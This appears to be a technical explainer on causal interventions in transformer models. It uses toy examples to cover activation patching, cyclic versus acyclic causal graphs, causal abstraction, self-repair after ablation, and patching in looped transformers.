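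A model can tolerate deleted and repeated layers for different reasons. In the following examples, the state starts at 1 and the model normally runs two identical layers.

| What each layer does | One run | Two runs (normal) | Three runs | 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves halfway to 3 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.75 | 3 |
| Raises any state below 2 to 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Adds 1% | 1.01 | 1.020 | 1.030 | 2.70 |

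The first rule refines an estimate. The second makes one of the layers redundant, because the other has already done the same work. The third hardly changes the state on each run, so removing or adding a run makes little difference, whatever the layer is for. All three models stay fairly close to their normal result when a layer runs one time more or fewer. Repeating the layer many times distinguishes them, because the state keeps moving under the third rule but settles under the other two.

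The middle layers of real models don't seem to converge when repeated. Without damping, more passes do more damage. Chen and colleagues also tried several methods that speed up convergence when repeated steps approach a fixed point, but none reliably beat their simpler method. They infer that the repeated layers don't bring different states usefully closer together. The small changes in Llama's second half and the harmless noise in Gemma also fit the third rule, at least for a single extra pass.

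A model can still refine its prediction across 28 different layers, each suited to the states it receives, even if applying any one of them twice doesn't help. The readings and gradient measurements best support this kind of refinement in the second half of the layers, where the states come close to predictions of the next token.

The computation graph contains no cycle, whatever the results of these tests. Skipping, swapping or repeating layers changes which values the model computes, and damping adds a node for each average, but every arrow still leads from an earlier value to a later one.

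## Choosing a causal graph for interventions

Skipping, swapping and repeating layers are interventions, in which a researcher changes one part of a computation and observes what happens to the rest. A causal graph shows which values the change can affect. A transformer's unrolled computation graph does this, but it is usually too large to read, and merging its nodes to make it smaller can create cycles.

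### Changing one value

We intervene on a value in an acyclic graph by replacing the rule that computes it with a constant and recomputing everything downstream. Suppose we set h[1,2] in the masked two-layer toy transformer to 5.25 instead of 2.75. Only h[2,2] and h[2,3] are downstream. When we recompute them, h[2,2] rises from 3.8125 to 6.9375 and h[2,3] rises from 6.736 to 7.153, while the other six values stay the same.

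An intervention like this always has exactly one result. *Theoretical Aspects of Cyclic Structural Causal Models* (Bongers, Peters and colleagues, 2016) explains why using structural causal models, which have one equation per variable. Fixing a variable removes the arrows into it and adds none, so an acyclic model stays acyclic, and acyclic equations always have a unique solution.

The 5.25 is the value h[1,2] would have if the second embedding were 4 instead of 2. Copying a value from one run into another like this is called activation patching. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) describes a patched run as one in which the program computes everything in the usual order but uses the supplied value at each patched location.

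Rerunning the whole toy model with embeddings 1, 4 and 4 raises the final state at position 3 by 0.806, to 7.542. The patch alone raises it by 0.417, so about 52% of the effect of changing the token goes through h[1,2] and the rest goes through h[1,3]. In a real model, these shares don't have to add up to 100%, because the later steps are nonlinear.

The copied value can also come from a different position or layer in the other run. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) copied a state from a run that included written-out reasoning to the last position of a run that had to answer directly. Lepori and colleagues copied states from deeper layers into shallower ones. Neither kind of copying creates a cycle, because the two runs have separate nodes and the program can finish the first run before it starts the second.

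### A sanity check for patching

If a program changes h[3,t] in a standard transformer with a causal mask, the only other states that can change are those in later layers at position t or later. The rest must stay the same up to rounding, so checking them is a way to test the code. In a 96-layer model with 1,000 tokens, changing h[3,500] should leave 50,406 of the 97,000 states unchanged.

| Observation | Likely cause |
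|---|---|
| Earlier positions change | The causal mask is missing, or padding has shifted the positions |
| Other positions in layer 3 change | The program patched the whole layer |
| Layers 0 to 2 change | The layer index is wrong, or the two runs had different inputs |
| Tiny differences appear everywhere | Rounding, for example because the runs processed different numbers of texts together |
| Nothing changes downstream | The program changed a copy of the state, or later positions read old cached values |

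Two further easy checks are to patch a state with its own value, which should change nothing, and to patch every position in a layer with states from another run, which should reproduce that run's answer. When Qasim and colleagues did the second, the model answered a question about France with "Canberra".

Which activations should change after an intervention depends on the model's design. In the Recurrent Transformer, changing h[3,t] can be expected to change layer 3 at later positions. The looped model that Logan trained starts each run from random numbers, so the patched and unpatched runs have to use the same numbers.

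### Groups that create cycles

We can add a third layer to the toy transformer and put h[1,1] and h[3,3] in group A and h[2,2] in group B. Raising h[1,1] by 1 raises h[2,2] by 0.25, so A affects B. Raising h[2,2] by 1 raises h[3,3] by about 0.167, so B also affects A. A graph with one node per group therefore has arrows in both directions, although the full graph contains only the chain h[1,1] → h[2,2] → h[3,3].

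This kind of grouping is easy to do by accident. For example, someone might create a single node for "the attention heads that handle names", although some of those heads are in early layers and others in late ones.

Changing A is also ambiguous. Adding 1 to either h[1,1] or h[3,3] would raise A's average by 0.5, but only the change to h[1,1] would affect B, raising it by 0.25. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017) describes the same problem with total cholesterol, which is the sum of two kinds. A model that includes only the total can't predict the effect of raising it, because the effect depends on which kind rises.

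Splitting A into its two states fixes this. A merged graph has a cycle whenever a path leaves a group and later returns to it, but it can also have a cycle without such a path. Suppose instead that A contains h[1,2] and h[2,1], and B contains h[1,1] and h[2,2]. No path leaves either group and returns, but h[1,2] affects h[2,2] and h[1,1] affects h[2,1], so the merged graph has arrows in both directions between A and B. It is safest to rerun the numbering test on the merged graph. Within one forward pass, merging all the states in a layer, or in several consecutive layers, never creates a cycle.

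### Layers grouped across generated tokens

Merging nodes by layer can create a cycle once the model generates text, because layer 2 then affects the choice of token, which affects layer 1 at the next position.

In the two-layer toy model, skipping layer 2 at position 3 leaves the final state at 5.167, so the program picks the token with embedding 4 instead of 8. Layer 1 then produces 5.375 at position 4 instead of 9.875. Skipping layer 2 therefore changed the output of layer 1, but only at the next position. To test whether layer 2 affects layer 1 within a forward pass, we can give both runs the same tokens, which removes the arrow through the choice of token. If the generated tokens must be free to change, we can instead keep a separate node for each layer at each position.

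States need a third index, s, for the generation step when a program computes the same position more than once. Suppose we patch h[1,2] to 5.25 while the program processes the prompt. With a cache, position 4 reads the patched value, and its final state is 12.599. Without a cache, the program recomputes h[1,2] as 2.75 in the next run, and the final state is 12.286, the same as without the patch. The chosen token is 8 in both cases. Writing the state as h[1,2,s] shows which copy we changed.

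### When a coarse graph is faithful

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) gives a general standard for merged graphs. Each coarse variable gets a group of detailed values and a rule for summarising them, and some detailed values may be left out. We can then predict the effect of an intervention either by intervening on the detailed model and summarising the result, or by making the corresponding intervention on the coarse model. The coarse model is faithful if the two predictions match for every intervention under consideration. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) calls any mismatch the abstraction error.

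In the toy transformer, the final state at position 3 is

h[2,3] = 7/6 × h[1,3] + 1/6 × (h[1,1] + h[1,2])

We can replace h[1,1] and h[1,2] with their sum, because raising either by 1 raises h[2,3] by the same amount. We can't replace all three states with their sum, because h[1,3] has seven times the effect of the others. The sum of the first two also doesn't work for predicting h[2,2], which depends more on h[1,2] than on h[1,1]. A coarse graph is therefore faithful only for particular interventions and outcomes.

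Geiger and colleagues illustrate the standard with a small network that receives two pairs of shapes and should answer "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The coarse model has one variable for whether the first pair matches, one for whether the second pair matches, and one for the answer.

To test this model, they copy the neurons for one pair from another run. Suppose the original shapes are triangle, triangle, triangle, square. Only the first pair matches, so the answer is "false". If the neurons for the first pair come from a run where that pair was square, triangle, the coarse model predicts "true", because neither pair matches. They built this network by hand so that every such prediction would be correct. For a trained network, they measure the share of interventions on which the coarse model and the network agree.

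Correct outputs alone are weaker evidence for a causal graph, because we can describe any model with two nodes, an input and an output, and predict its behaviour perfectly without learning anything about what happens in between.

Attribution graphs, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2025, are coarse graphs that show how a language model gets from one prompt to a prediction. Each node is a feature, a learned pattern of activity, at one position and one layer, so the graph has no cycles. To make the graph readable, researchers often merge related features into larger nodes, which can create cycles if the features come from different layers. The arrows describe a simplified substitute for the model, so researchers still have to test them by intervening on the model itself.

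### When a cycle is acceptable

Geiger and colleagues note that merging generally creates cycles, but they don't treat every cyclic result as a mistake. Their example is bubble sort, which repeatedly goes through a list and swaps neighbouring numbers that are in the wrong order. The list 3, 2, 1 becomes 2, 1, 3 after one pass and 1, 2, 3 after two. If each place in the list has a single node for its whole history, the first and second places affect each other, so the merged model is cyclic. It still correctly describes a process that ends with a sorted list.

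A cyclic summary can be exact if the process settles and each intervention stays in force. Suppose a program repeatedly updates two numbers simultaneously, using the rules x → 1 + 0.5y and y → 0.5x. From any start, they settle at x = 4/3 and y = 2/3, which also solves the cyclic equations x = 1 + 0.5y and y = 0.5x. If we hold y at 2 throughout, x settles at 2, which matches the first equation. If we set y to 2 only once, the effect fades and x returns to 4/3. The cyclic equations can't describe that intervention, but the unrolled graph can. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* proves the general result for linear processes in which every step brings different states closer together and the outside inputs stay constant.

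Cyclic models must also have a unique solution, both before and after an intervention. Bongers and colleagues give an example that loses its solution. With all the random terms set to 1, the equations are

x₁ = x₂ + 1

x₂ = x₁ + x₃ + 1

x₃ = −x₁ + 1

The only solution is x₁ = 3, x₂ = 2 and x₃ = −2. If we set x₃ to 1, the first equation makes x₁ one more than x₂ and the second makes x₂ two more than x₁, so there is no solution. If we also set x₂ to 1, the equations have a solution again. Other cyclic models have more than one solution. In another example from the same paper, two variables must be equal, and the equations hold if both are 3 or if both are −3.

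One way to rule out these problems is to require a unique solution for every subset of the variables, whatever values the others take. *Conditional independences and causal relations implied by sets of equations* (2020) calls such models simple. According to *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Latent Selection* (2024), simple models include all acyclic models and some with weak cycles.

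Few networks need a cyclic causal graph. Standard, recurrent and looped transformers all have acyclic graphs when unrolled. Deep equilibrium models need one if the graph contains the solution z itself instead of the solver's successive estimates of z. Holding one entry of z fixed removes that entry's equation, and the remaining equations may have no solution even if the full set had one. Changing a single estimate is a different intervention, and the solver may still converge to the original solution.

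### Self-repair

When researchers remove a component from a language model, later components sometimes partly compensate for the loss. This is called self-repair, a name that misleadingly suggests information about the damage travels back to the damaged part. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes self-repair for whole attention layers and reports it even in models trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause.

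Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured self-repair for single attention heads in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*. They calculated how much a head's output directly adds to the score of the correct next token. Then they replaced that output with the head's output on unrelated text and measured how much the score fell. If the head directly adds 0.5 but the score falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

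"Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" found self-repair when many later heads were removed, across several model families. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the layers after the removed head overcompensated, so the model predicted better without the head.

A layer can compensate for a removed component without having a mechanism to detect the removal. Suppose a score starts at 1, a head adds 2, and a later layer subtracts a quarter of the result. The score ends at 2.25 with the head and 0.75 without it, so removing the head lowers the score by 1.5 instead of 2. The later layer follows the same rule in both runs. Rushing and Nanda found MLP neurons that similarly erase less when an earlier component has written less.

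Part of the effect, perhaps 30%, comes from layer norm. The final layer norm divides the state by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head often makes the state shorter, which makes everything that remains count for more. If the correct token's score is 10 and the remaining state is scaled up by 2%, removing a head that contributes 0.5 changes the score by

0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31

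The score falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, even if no attention head or MLP responds.

Other components are backups that do little until the main component is removed. For example, of the two layers that each raise any state below 2 up to 2, the second changes nothing unless the first is removed. The arrow between the two layers exists even before the removal, but a coarse graph based only on undamaged runs could easily omit it.

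*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) finds backup components by removing the main ones and looking for others whose removal then matters more. In GPT-2 small, on sentences where the model has to choose between two names, adding these backups to the known circuit reduced a measure of the circuit's incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that much apparent repair comes from components that already oppose the main ones in the undamaged model. On the same task, all seven heads that followed its proposed rule were components of this kind.

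In each of these cases, the response occurs downstream of the removed component, and the sanity check can confirm that nothing upstream changes.

*Is One Layer Enough?* counts self-repair as support for iterative inference, because later layers seem to correct earlier ones. Rushing and Nanda call their evidence for that link preliminary. Layer norm would produce some self-repair even if the layers didn't refine anything, so self-repair is weak evidence for iterative inference.

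### Changing states and weights in looped models

In a looped transformer, "the output of layer 2" is ambiguous unless we specify the repetition. A change to one state takes effect at one repetition and then spreads downstream, while a change to a shared weight, such as the factor α in the toy transformer at position 1, acts at every repetition.

| Change | After first run | After second run |
|---|---|---|
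| None | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| Set the first result to 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Raise the shared α from 0.5 to 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Raise α to 1 in the second run only | 1.5 | 3 |

The last change isn't possible while the weights are shared. It requires giving the second run its own copy of α.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether changing shared weights could target particular repetitions. They altered the MLP weights that seemed to matter most for a chosen range of repetitions. The damage was no greater inside that range than outside it, and it accumulated from one repetition to the next.

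Patching can target the states in a single repetition of a looped transformer's layers. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) trained small looped transformers to combine facts, for example to find the spouse of the performer of "Imagine". Models trained on chains of up to 40 facts seemed to handle chains of 80. To check this, the researchers replaced the states of a 60-step question one at a time with states from another question, at every position and at every layer of every repetition.

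Only the last few relations in the question strongly affected the answer. The models had learned a shortcut, because those relations were often enough to identify the answer in that dataset. Kohli and colleagues then built a new dataset to remove the shortcut.

They also used patching to learn why looping helps with two-step questions. They corrupted the first step, then restored the original state at one layer at a time. For facts that training had never combined, an ordinary eight-layer model found the intermediate answer only around layer 7, too late to use it for the second step. In the looped model, restoring the state at any layer of the first repetition affected the answer, and later repetitions could reuse the same stored facts. These were small models trained on artificial facts, so large language models may behave differently.

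A patch's effect can also disappear in later repetitions. Zhang and colleagues replaced states at positions that their models had already solved. In one model, the next repetition almost always restored the correct value, while in three others the damage was nearly total and permanent. The restored value is a new node, computed after the patched one, but in a graph that merged all repetitions, the state would seem to correct itself.

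A patch that has no effect on the final answer may therefore have changed an important state that the model later recomputed. To detect such a change, we have to compare the states after each repetition as well as the final outputs. Attribution graphs have a related limitation in looped models. Zhang and colleagues proved that settled repetitions always match, and their proof also covers these graphs, so graphs of settled repetitions can't show what the model did earlier.
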